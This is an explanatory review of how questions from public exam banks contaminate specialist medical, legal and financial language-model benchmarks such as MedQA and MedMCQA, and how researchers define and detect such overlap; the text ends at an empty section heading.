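# Contamination of small specialist benchmarks built from public question banks

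## Where specialist benchmarks and specialist models get their text

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. Specialist benchmarks each cover a single profession. The best-known medical ones consist of multiple-choice exam questions, which are plentiful and easy to mark by computer. These questions come from question banks, which are collections of exam or practice questions with answers, published by examiners, exam-preparation companies, teachers or students.

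Many public question banks are on the open web, where developers collect text to train language models. A benchmark built from these banks can therefore be contaminated, meaning that its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Contamination can raise a model's score above what it would achieve on equally hard new questions. The risk is greater for specialist models, which developers train on text from one field, either from the start or as further training. Developers of these models seek out medical or legal pages, which include pages of exam questions.

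### From question bank to benchmark

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, introduced MedQA, whose English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They scraped the questions from three preparation sites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. After removing duplicates, they split the questions at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development (tuning a model before the test) and 1,273 for testing. To stay within fair use, they also shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option per question. The origin of the questions is less clear in later accounts. For example, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, credit them to the National Board of Medical Examiners, which runs the exam. The source matters because a free preparation site, unlike an exam board with live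 questions, cannot keep its questions secret.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 questions for Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams gathered from open websites, books and the examiners' own sites. Pal and colleagues split the questions by exam instead of at random, with 182,822 training questions from mock tests, 4,183 development questions from one national exam (NEET PG) and 6,150 test questions from another (AIIMS PG). Because exams reuse questions, they also compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, and removed near-copies from the development and test sets. This prevents leakage between the splits, but not leakage from copies elsewhere on the web. Because the test answers are not public, developers commonly report scores on the development questions, whose answers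 anyone can download.

Specialist developers borrow the professional sections of MMLU, a general benchmark with 57 subjects. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). The Professional Medicine section has 272 questions, according to *MedPAIR* (2025). MMLU is also a financial example, because its business topics include finance and accounting.

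In law, *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) introduces Bar Exam QA, which combines past US bar exam questions released by the National Conference of Bar Examiners with practice questions from a 2013 commercial workbook. Only the historical questions are public, and they are also in MMLU's auxiliary training set, so models may well have trained on them. *LEXam* (2025) draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich's public website. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) instead uses a practice exam bought from the examiners, chosen because earlier models seemed unlikely to have learned from it.

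Medbullets is the name of both a preparation site and a benchmark. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* by following links that the site had posted on X and collecting 308 questions that were public between April 2022 and December 2023. None of them appears in MedQA, although MedQA drew on the same site. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) describes these newer questions as less likely than MedQA's to have appeared in pretraining data. That was a fair guess in 2024, but it becomes less reliable with every later web crawl.

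### Where a question can enter during training

General pretraining comes first. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across billions of tokens of mixed text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, used 46 million general documents for a very small model of 0.1 billion parameters. An exam question can get into this text without anyone choosing it, as long as a crawler fetches the page and the clean-up rules keep it.

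In continued pretraining, developers train a general model further on raw text from one field. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, trained the general model Llama-2 on a further 48.1 billion tokens of PubMed papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines, with 1% general text to limit forgetting. Newer corpora can be far larger. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes one of about 640 billion tokens, including medical images.

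Other teams filter general web crawls for pages in their domain. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) extracts German medical pages from FineWeb2, a cleaned web crawl that includes forum posts and blogs. A large language model labels a sample of pages, and a classifier that needs less compute learns from those labels and sorts millions of documents. *RedSage* (2026) applies a similar classifier to cybersecurity, and *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) filters Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for Japanese finance.

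Filtering of this kind concentrates exam questions. If a filter keeps one page in twenty overall but nearly every page of medical exam questions, those pages become about twenty times as common in the filtered corpus as in the original crawl. Quality filters may add to the effect. The strongest filter in *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of French medical text, favours educational quality and a high density of medical terms, and an exam question with a worked explanation would probably score well on both. The project also offers a version of its corpus rephrased by a language model. Rephrasing could turn an exam question into a semantic duplicate, a text that asks the same thing in different words, which a search for identical strings would miss.

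A corpus of scientific literature is safer, at least for exam questions. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about a pool of PubMed texts. The pool can contain the abstracts used in PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, but MedQA and MedMCQA questions come from exams, so their text has no direct route into the pool. Exam questions can still enter through papers that reprint them, though this route is narrower.

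Some developers add a final training phase on a smaller body of selected text, which can closely resemble the test questions. Rahman and colleagues cut their general collection into 2 million chunks of about 1,000 words. They converted each chunk, and each of about 50,000 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then scored each chunk by its average similarity to the five nearest questions and, for each benchmark, kept the top-scoring half. They used 10,178 MedQA questions, exactly the size of the training split, so they presumably did not use the test questions. But MedQA was split at random, so web pages that resemble its training questions will resemble its test questions too.

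Rahman and colleagues' leak check found 22 chunks that shared a run of 20 words with a benchmark. On inspection, all the matches were stock biomedical phrases. It is hard to know how far to trust this result. They describe a final corpus of 3 million chunks with almost no duplicates, but a pool of 2 million cannot yield that many. They also argue that leaked answers would have raised the MedQA and MedMCQA scores, and that both stayed very low, yet their abstract says the model beat every larger baseline on MedMCQA.

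Instruction tuning comes last and teaches the model to respond to requests, using pairs of questions and good answers. A test question that slips in at this stage arrives in exam format with its answer attached. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, pooled seven public question sets, MedQA and MedMCQA among them, and had a language model write 184,500 more questions, each modelled on five existing ones. A stray test item in such a pool can therefore produce variants of itself. Their filter removed 4,197 of 600,361 examples, mostly test questions from MedMCQA and PubMedQA. (Many developers also train on official training splits on purpose, which is a different matter.)

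### Domain text from the first step

In 2026 several groups studied a different order, specialized pretraining, in which developers mix domain text into general pretraining from the beginning. Domain text is scarce, so they repeat it. The number of passes through the domain corpus is the number of domain tokens in the run divided by the size of the corpus. If domain text fills 5% of a 400-billion-token run, the run uses 20 billion domain tokens and goes through a 1-billion-token corpus 20 times.

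*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarizes earlier work on single corpora, where a few passes over the same text do about as well as fresh text and heavier reuse brings diminishing returns. The results differ when the repeated text is mixed with other data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes experiments that trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters on a small target source combined with practically unlimited generic text. The best number of repeats rose steadily with the training budget. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested up to 32 repeats of scientific papers or code within unrepeated web text. The web text may have reduced the harm from repeating the papers, but it made no difference for code. GPT-3 was trained on 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia portion and less than one pass over its web crawl.

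Heavy repetition also occurs when models are trained on a single source. In *BioMedLM*, Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on only PubMed text, making 8.67 passes over a corpus of 34.6 billion tokens.

The mixture studies measure how well a model predicts text, not contamination. They still have a fairly direct implication for benchmarks, because a test question inside the domain corpus is repeated as often as the text around it. If the corpus contains five copies of a question and is repeated 20 times in training, the model sees the question 100 times. Removing the duplicates reduces that to 20.

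### How one question multiplies

One question in MedMCQA is about which ultrasound finding is most strongly associated with aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes. Like the rest of the dataset, it came from an entrance exam or a mock test and was available in a book or on a website for students to practise with. Pal and colleagues then put the dataset online, where anyone can download it and mirror the file, convert it to another format or turn it into flashcards. Such copies are hard to count, and copies of this particular question are likely but not documented.

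The printed copies are easier to trace. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM, prints the question as its sample of MedMCQA. A year later, Hernández Cano and colleagues also printed it, with its options and correct answer, but mislabeled it as a MedQA prompt. The general text in their training corpus came from RedPajama, a public collection that includes papers from the preprint server arXiv. A later model trained on a newer collection of this kind can take in the question, options and answer in a single passage.

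Papers often reprint benchmark questions. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) contains a complete MedQA question with its four options, *MedMASLab* (2026) has an appendix of sample questions from several medical benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues printed examples with the right answer in bold. Each paper exposes only a few items, while preparation sites and copies of whole datasets can expose thousands at once.

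### Why the size of a test matters

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each MMLU subject at least 100 test questions. On a 100-question test, each question is worth one percentage point, compared with 0.08 points on MedQA, so a few leaked questions can visibly change the score. Chance can also change the score, and the usual way to account for it is a 95% confidence interval, which Griot and colleagues calculate as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions.

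A score of 92% on 100 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is uncertain by about 5 points either way. For a score of 85% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the margin is about 2 points. The table applies the standard error formula to a score of 85% on each test.

| Test | Questions scored | Margin at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest MMLU subjects | 100 | ±7.0 points |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 272 | ±4.2 points |
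| Medbullets | 308 | ±4.0 points |
| MedQA (US test set) | 1,273 | ±2.0 points |
| MedMCQA (development set) | 4,183 | ±1.1 points |

Published rankings often depend on smaller differences than this. *MedPsy* (2026) lists MedQA scores of 84.39% for its own 4-billion-parameter model and 83.29% for Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, a gap of about 14 questions. The averages alone are not enough to tell which model is better. Because both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise than two separate confidence intervals.

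The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were included in the test. Contamination shifts the score itself, and adding questions does not correct the shift, so a large leaked test gives a narrow interval around the wrong score. On a short test, contamination is hard to distinguish from chance. If four leaked items turn wrong answers into right ones on a 100-question subject, the score rises by four points, which is still within the range that chance could explain.

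## What counts as contamination

The idea of contamination is simple, but its boundaries are hard to draw. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues point out in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) that it is unclear whether part of a question should count, how large that part must be, or whether a single copy among 1.4 trillion tokens gives a model any real advantage.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) formally defines contamination as any leakage of information that points to the correct answer to at least one test question. It represents the test set as *D* and the contaminated training text as *f*(*D*), where the function *f* can copy the whole test, pick out some questions, scatter them among other documents, reword them, remove parts or add material. These changes can be combined, for example when a website reposts half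 of a test with the wording altered.

This definition requires the training text to derive from the test, so an ordinary textbook does not count. The definition is harder to apply to public question banks. MedQA's questions were on preparation sites before the benchmark existed, so the benchmark derives from the sites rather than the reverse. But the order makes no difference to the score, because a model trained on those sites has still been exposed to the questions.

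### Kinds of overlap

In a made-up exam question, a 58-year-old man develops gout a few weeks after starting a drug for high blood pressure, and the test-taker must choose which of four drugs is responsible. The answer is hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that raises uric acid.

The training data may contain this question without its answer, for example in a handout whose answer key is in another file. Palavalli and colleagues do not call this contamination, although they expect it to raise scores somewhat. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, count it as a milder form of contamination than a question with its answer. They looked for test questions on web pages that are also in Common Crawl. For MMLU, 24.3% of 13,987 questions appeared with the answer and 4.8% without it. For C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, the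 shares were 40.6% and 5.1%. So a page that contains a question usually contains its answer too. It still seems sensible to count questions without answers and report them separately, because another page may supply the key, which is nearly useless by itself if it is only a list of letters.

Copies also differ in wording. A verbatim copy is identical apart from formatting, while a near copy has small changes, such as a different patient age or reordered options. MedQA's creators shuffled the options and deleted one wrong answer, so the original page on a preparation site is only a near copy of the MedQA item, and a matching rule that includes the options may miss it.

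A flashcard that asks which blood pressure drug can bring on gout is a semantic duplicate of the made-up question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses a functional criterion for such duplicates: learning to solve the training item must be enough to solve the test item. This works well for the programming tasks and logic puzzles in the paper, where one algorithm can solve many problems, but less well for medical facts. A general question about the side effects of diuretics might meet the criterion, and so might hundreds of others, so the label could cover most of pharmacology. A better criterion for exam questions is that both texts ask the same thing.

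Finally, the training text and the benchmark can share a source without sharing any questions. A model might train on 5,000 questions from a preparation site and then take a test made of 1,000 others from the same site. The same editors may have written both sets, with the same favourite topics and the same kinds of wrong options. In a survey cited by *BAITBENCH* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan found that having samples from the same source in both the training and test sets was one of the most common types of leakage in the fields they covered. This falls outside the definition of contamination because no test item has leaked, but the score may still overstate how well the model would do on questions by other writers.

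### Defining contamination by its effect

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) calls a model contaminated if its score on a benchmark, relative to other models, is significantly higher than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict. The paper rejects definitions based on what is in the training data. In its example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Other models' results on both benchmarks predict that it will score 37% on the one being tested, but it scores 72%, and the paper counts the 35-point difference as contamination.

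Comparing a model's results across different reference benchmarks shows how narrow its advantage is. If its score drops on rephrased questions, the model has learned the exact wording. If the score holds up on rephrased questions but drops on new ones of the same type, the advantage is limited to the original questions. Dekoninck and colleagues regard it as least serious when a model does well on new questions of the same type but falls behind on a different benchmark for the same task.

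This approach needs no access to training data, and it covers developers who never train on a test but use its scores to choose between versions of their model. But it equates contamination with inflation, the part of a score that would vanish on equally hard unseen questions. Under that definition, nobody can ask how much a leaked question raises a score, or find that it had no effect. Singh and colleagues run into this problem because their method judges matches by their effect on scores. The Pythia models showed no significant gain on three benchmarks despite many matches in their training data. The matches may have been false alarms, or the models may have been too weak to benefit from real copies. Treating the presence of leaked questions separately from their effect on scores leaves both possibilities open.

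### Textbooks and training splits

Singh and colleagues treat a word-for-word copy of a factual question as contamination. In most cases they do not treat other text with a similar meaning as contamination, because models need such text for any test of knowledge. A model that links diuretics to gout, for example, must have learned the link from some text, and learning it from a textbook is no more cheating than it is for a medical student. A model that has learned the fact this way can also be expected to answer a question that names the drug and asks for the side effect, whereas one that has only memorized an exam item may fail.

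Training on a benchmark's official training split is also legitimate. The benchmark's creators published those questions for this purpose, and Palavalli and colleagues say that training on them is not contamination of the test set. However, a model trained this way cannot be called "zero-shot", a term for models that had no training on the task before the test.

Some leak checks allow for models being trained on a benchmark's training split. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, indexes all runs of 13 words from its benchmarks' test questions, after removing very common words. It then deletes every run that also appears in the training split, so that the check does not flag training questions. As a result, if a question bank reuses a long patient description in both splits with a different final question, the check may miss the description.

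The harm in training on a benchmark's official training split depends on how its creators divided the questions. MedMCQA's training and test questions come from different exams, but MedQA's come from one pool, drawn from three exam preparation sites. A good MedQA score after training on its split therefore shows that the model can answer more questions from those sites, which is a narrower ability than general medical competence.

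Training on a split that isn't labeled "test" can also be contamination. When developers report MedMCQA scores on the development questions, those questions serve as the test, so training on them is contamination. One benchmark's training split can contain another's test questions. For example, a developer who uses MMLU's auxiliary training set as intended contaminates Bar Exam QA.

### Practising the test format

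Knowing a fact and being able to use it in a given format are partly separate skills. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a set of facts became retrievable during pretraining. The facts became retrievable through sentence completion at about step 70,000, through multiple-choice questions at step 99,000, and through negated multiple-choice questions only at step 868,000. A model can therefore score higher on a medical exam by getting better at the question format, without learning any more medicine.

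Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that such practice distorts comparisons between models even when no test item leaks. They evaluated 56 base models (models without instruction tuning), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare models with different training budgets, they fitted the equation

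*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. The fit also estimates *α*, the rate at which accuracy grows with computing power.

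The newer models' advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same practice data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Afterwards the advantage was half a percentage point on each test and no longer statistically significant, because the older models had caught up, some of them from the level of random guessing.

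Leaked questions could in principle explain the original gap, so the researchers also changed the format. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is the option text it rates most probable. In this format newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models scored 11 to 12 points higher. Converting MMLU to the cloze format removed the gap there. Memorized exam pages might also help most in their printed format, so the format change alone does not rule out leaks. But it is hard to see why the benefit of leaked MMLU questions would vanish after practice on other questions. The result is an average over many models, so any single one could still have seen the test.

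The ranking of model families changed as well. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 clearly beat Llama 2, and Pythia did no better than chance on either benchmark. Afterwards, all three followed much the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training models for the test misconduct, and they doubt anyone could ban it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organizers allowed. They propose giving every model the same preparation before the test.

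Many developers tune a medical model on thousands of exam questions and then compare it with the general model it started from. The difference in their scores reflects both new medical knowledge and extra exam practice, and may come mostly from the practice. A fairer comparison would first tune the general model on the same questions.

### How much do the test questions themselves add?

Palavalli and colleagues tested their categories on the 2019 model GPT-2 Large. They split each dataset equally into a training part, an extra "in-domain" part and a test part. In the contaminated condition, they continued the model's pretraining on the test part, mixed with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned it on the training part. In the control condition, they replaced the test part with the in-domain part, so the model saw equally relevant questions but no test items. A baseline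 model received only the fine-tuning. They ran each condition three times, with the data in a different order each time.

Two of the datasets contain questions. SQuAD has short-answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and the Children's Book Test (CBT) has multiple-choice questions about passages from children's books. The researchers also altered the material in several ways, making each change to both the test part and the in-domain part. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the official one.

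| Material in continued pretraining | SQuAD: test part | SQuAD: in-domain part | CBT: test part | CBT: in-domain part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Scattered through web text | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 42.9 |
| Passage removed | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Answers written by GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| Changed question format | 48.1 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
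| Extra text added to passage | 53.6 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 |

The baseline scored 41.8% on SQuAD and 19.4% on CBT. Fine-tuning directly on the test questions gave 55.7% and 54.3%.

On SQuAD, in-domain questions raised the score by almost 11 points. Using the test questions instead added only one more point, about as much as the scores varied between runs. The pattern was similar for summaries. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations, the baseline scored 25.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. In-domain material raised this to 26.4, and the test material raised it to 27.0. On XSum, a set of news articles, the baseline scored 19.8, compared with 20.0 for in-domain material and 20.1 for the test material.

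CBT, the only multiple-choice test, is the exception. There the unaltered test questions gave 8 points more than in-domain questions. Removing the wrong options from the pretraining material shrank the gap to 1.5 points, mostly because the in-domain questions became more useful. So even within one dataset, how much a model gains from having seen the test depends heavily on the form in which it saw it.

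The "in-domain" material in these experiments was other items from the same dataset, which makes it a shared source in the sense above, not a general collection of medical papers. For specialist models, the experiments suggest that removing every test question from a domain crawl may not remove much of the advantage if thousands of other questions from the same bank remain. They also suggest that a jump in score after domain training is weak evidence of a leak, since those other questions can produce a similar jump.

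The numbers may not carry over well to current models. Before any extra training, GPT-2 Large got about 1% of the answers right on both question sets, so much of the benefit of in-domain material probably came from learning what the task was. Current models can already answer multiple-choice questions, so they have less to gain in this way. Larger models also memorize more, which could increase the added value of the test questions themselves. Both differences would make leaked items matter more than they did for GPT-2. The timing of the exposure would make them matter less, because GPT-2 saw the material near the end of its training, when it may have had an unusually strong effect. Sister items still matter for recent models, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training such models on duplicates of some benchmark items could also raise scores on the others. None of these experiments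 used medical, legal or financial exams.

### Hard cases

Suppose a preparation site has the gout question with a patient of 61 instead of 58. The answer stays the same, so this is a near copy and counts as contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's models, includes a useful test for such cases, in which a language model reads a training text and a benchmark question and judges whether the text would give an unfair advantage on the question. One of the test's categories covers problems that use the same method and differ only in surface details or numbers.

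In medicine, however, a patient's age often affects the correct answer. The most likely cause of bacterial meningitis is group B streptococcus in a newborn but *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in a 60-year-old. A matching program would rate the two questions as nearly identical, but a model that has memorized the newborn's case may give the wrong answer for the older patient, so the overlap could lower its score.

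A guideline sentence that settles the answer to a test question is harder to classify. If the test is meant to measure knowledge of guidelines, the model should have read them. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a private genomics benchmark built from published case reports, where a model could recall the link between gene and disease from the report without reasoning about the evidence. They call this derivative contamination and consider it endemic in fields such as law and clinical genomics, where someone must document the right answer publicly before a test can use it.

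Angulo and colleagues distinguish a leaked question from a leaked source document by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. This test works for questions written for a benchmark, but not for MedQA, because its questions would still have been on exam preparation sites if the benchmark file had been hidden. For benchmarks built from public banks, a simpler test is whether the training text contains the question or only the facts behind it.

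If the training data includes a forum thread in which students argue over the gout question and settle on the wrong drug, the thread counts as contamination because it contains the question. It may not help the model, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that repeated public discussion may affect scores differently from exact copies. But flawed answers can still be useful on average. In the GPT-2 experiments, GPT-3.5's answers to SQuAD questions matched the official ones exactly only 75% of the time, yet training on them worked almost as well as training on the official answers. The students in a thread may also rule out two of the four options before they choose the wrong drug.

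The last case is an exam question that a candidate remembers and a preparation company rewrites with a new patient and new wording. If the original later becomes part of a benchmark, the rewrite is a semantic duplicate as long as it keeps the clue that decides the answer, which here is gout soon after the patient starts a new blood pressure drug. A rewrite that keeps only the general topic of diuretics is ordinary study material. Two companies can also rewrite the same recalled question independently. Their versions may share hardly any wording, so a developer who removes one from the training data could easily miss the other.

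### A working criterion

Whether an exposure is a problem depends on what the score is meant to show. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. It is clearer to use "contamination" for the presence of test questions, as above, and to use their criterion to judge whether an exposure, contamination or not, undermines a given claim.

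What counts as contamination depends on what a developer claims a MedQA score shows. If the claim is only that the model can answer questions in the style of three preparation sites, training on other questions from those sites is fair, and copies of the test items are the main concern. If the claim is that the model knows the medicine behind the US licensing exam, training on textbooks and guidelines is still fair, but heavy training on the sites' other questions is a problem, because some of the score may come from familiarity with the question bank. If the claim is that specialist training taught the model more medicine than the general model knew, the developer has to give both models the same exam practice. If the claim is that the model can diagnose patients unlike any it has read about, even training on the published case report behind a question is a problem.

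## How often test questions turn up in training data

Searches of training data have found anywhere from none to about half of a benchmark's questions. Much of this variation arises because questions from public banks turn up far more often than questions that experts wrote for the test. The rest depends on which texts the researchers searched and on their rule for when two texts count as the same.

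### Matching rules

Most rules for finding test questions in training data compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The 8-grams of a question are its words 1 to 8, 2 to 9 and so on, so a question of *w* words has *w* − 7 of them. The simplest rule counts a single shared n-gram as a match. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* took such a rule from the GPT-3 paper and dropped every PubMed text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question, its context or its answer.

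A stricter rule requires most of the n-grams to match. Hernández Cano and colleagues fine-tuned their medical model MEDITRON on exam questions with written explanations, and used such a rule to check that none came from MedQA's test set. They pooled every 8-gram from the test questions and calculated what share of each training question's 8-grams appeared in the pool, with 80% as the threshold for removal. They found no duplicates. The check covered only these fine-tuning questions, not the papers and guidelines used in the model's continued pretraining.

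Some researchers instead look for long runs of identical characters. In a version from Google, a question overlaps with the training data if a document contains the whole question or 512 consecutive characters of it (roughly 80 words). Shorter questions therefore have to match in full.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, cut each question into pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and look up each piece in the corpus. The result is a share:

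*η* = pieces that occur in the corpus ÷ all pieces

They call a question "clean" if *η* is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. The pieces can come from different documents, so a dirty question may not appear whole in any one of them, although at 80% it usually will.

All of these rules need identical wording. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, relax this with a "soft" search that accepts similar words. They represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and compare the question with the corpus word by word. If *cᵢ* is the similarity of the *i*-th pair of words, with 1 as the maximum, the similarity of the two phrases is

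*S* = 1 − log(1 + Σ(*β*^(1 − *cᵢ*) − 1))

where *β* is 10,000 and also the base of the logarithm. The formula gives a value close to the lowest of the word similarities, so one badly matched word is enough to sink a phrase. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the phrase similarity is 0.62. Extra or missing words lower it further, though a missing "the" costs little. A ten-word piece of a question counts as found if the corpus contains a phrase with a similarity of at least 0.6, and a question is dirty if at least 80% of its pieces count. Because the method works word by word, it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss "hypertension" where the question has "high blood pressure".

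Embedding search compares the meaning of whole passages, so it can find reworded questions, but it also finds many texts that are merely similar. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which presents a medical model, inspected all 12 pairs of training and test examples with a similarity above 0.9 and found that 8 shared only generic phrasing, such as an opening that gives a patient's age and sex. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to find candidates and have a language model judge whether each one is a real duplicate.

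### One question under five rules

Suppose a benchmark contains this fuller version of the made-up gout question:

> A 58-year-old man comes to the clinic with sudden severe pain in his right big toe. Three weeks ago he began taking a new drug for high blood pressure. The joint is red, swollen and very tender. Which of the following drugs most likely caused his symptoms?

The question has 51 words, counting "58-year-old" as one, and 271 characters. It contains 44 8-grams and 42 pieces of 50 characters. Suppose the training data contain one of three other texts. The "new age" copy changes the patient's age to 61. The "synonyms" copy also changes his age to 61, and replaces "clinic" with "office", "began" with "started" and "very" with "extremely". The third text is an unrelated question of the same length that ends with the same sentence.

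| Rule | New age | Synonyms | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared 13-gram | Match | Match | Match |
| 80% of 8-grams | Match (95%) | No match (48%) | No match (14%) |
| 512 characters or whole question | No match | No match | No match |
| 120 characters or whole question | Match | No match | No match |
| 50-character pieces | Dirty (95%) | Suspicious (36%) | Clean (10%) |

Changing the age breaks only two of the 44 8-grams because the age comes near the beginning. Each synonym breaks seven or eight, so after all four small edits only 21 of the 44 still match. Any reader would recognize the edited copy at once, but only the 13-gram rule matches it. That rule also matches the unrelated question, whose last sentence has exactly 13 words. Exam questions often contain such stock sentences, so a loose rule overcounts more in this field than in fiction.

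The 512-character rule misses even the copy in which only the age was changed, because the question is shorter than 512 characters and its full text no longer matches. A low contamination figure under this rule is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

### The Med-PaLM 2 search

The most detailed search for medical exam questions comes from Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* introduced Med-PaLM 2, a medical version of Google's general model PaLM 2. They searched PaLM 2's training corpus for the questions of nine medical tests, using the 512-character rule. They left the answer options out of the search because websites format and order them differently. A page with the question but no answer therefore also counts as overlap.

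In the table, the gap is the score on overlapping questions minus the score on the rest, with its confidence interval in brackets. The last column shows the overlap when Singhal and colleagues shortened the required run to 120 characters.

| Test | Overlap at 512 characters | Score without overlap | Score with overlap | Gap in points | Overlap at 120 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 85.3% | 91.7% | +6.3 (−20.8 to 13.5) | 11.2% |
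| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 74.1% | 66.7% | −7.4 (−44.3 to 16.6) | 13.4% |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 70.5% | 75.0% | +4.6 (1.3 to 7.7) | 24.4% |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 55 of 265 (20.8%) | 88.6% | 87.3% | −1.3 (−13.2 to 6.8) | 21.1% |
| MMLU Medical Genetics | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 92.3% | 91.7% | −0.6 (−12.8 to 11.0) | 56.0% |
| MMLU Anatomy | 37 of 135 (27.4%) | 82.7% | 89.2% | +6.5 (−8.7 to 17.4) | 28.9% |
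| MMLU Professional Medicine | 79 of 272 (29.0%) | 89.1% | 92.4% | +3.3 (−5.5 to 9.9) | 54.8% |
| MMLU College Biology | 60 of 144 (41.7%) | 95.2% | 96.7% | +1.4 (−7.1 to 8.7) | 47.9% |
| MMLU College Medicine | 47 of 173 (27.2%) | 78.6% | 91.5% | +12.9 (−0.1 to 22.4) | 40.5% |

Across the six MMLU subjects, 326 of 1,089 questions (30%) overlapped. For MedQA the figure was under 1%, although its questions also came from public websites.

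Question length probably explains part of the difference. Many MedMCQA questions are a single sentence, so the whole question has to match, which happens on any page that reprints it exactly. A MedQA question usually describes a patient at length, and a copy with a few edits no longer contains 512 unbroken characters of the original. This would explain why requiring a shorter run of matching characters had more effect on tests with long patient descriptions, raising the number of overlapping questions from 12 to 142 in MedQA and from 79 to 149 in Professional Medicine, but only from 893 to 1,021 in MedMCQA.

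Some of the extra MedQA matches may be false. A run of 120 characters is about 20 words, and two unrelated patients can easily share a 20-word list of normal findings. The accuracy gap on MedQA shrank from 6.3 points to 0.6 under the looser rule, which could reflect false matches or real copies that did not help the model. The true proportion of MedQA questions in that corpus could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 11%, or higher if the corpus contained reworded versions. Later corpora have had more time to accumulate copies.

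### From overlap to inflation

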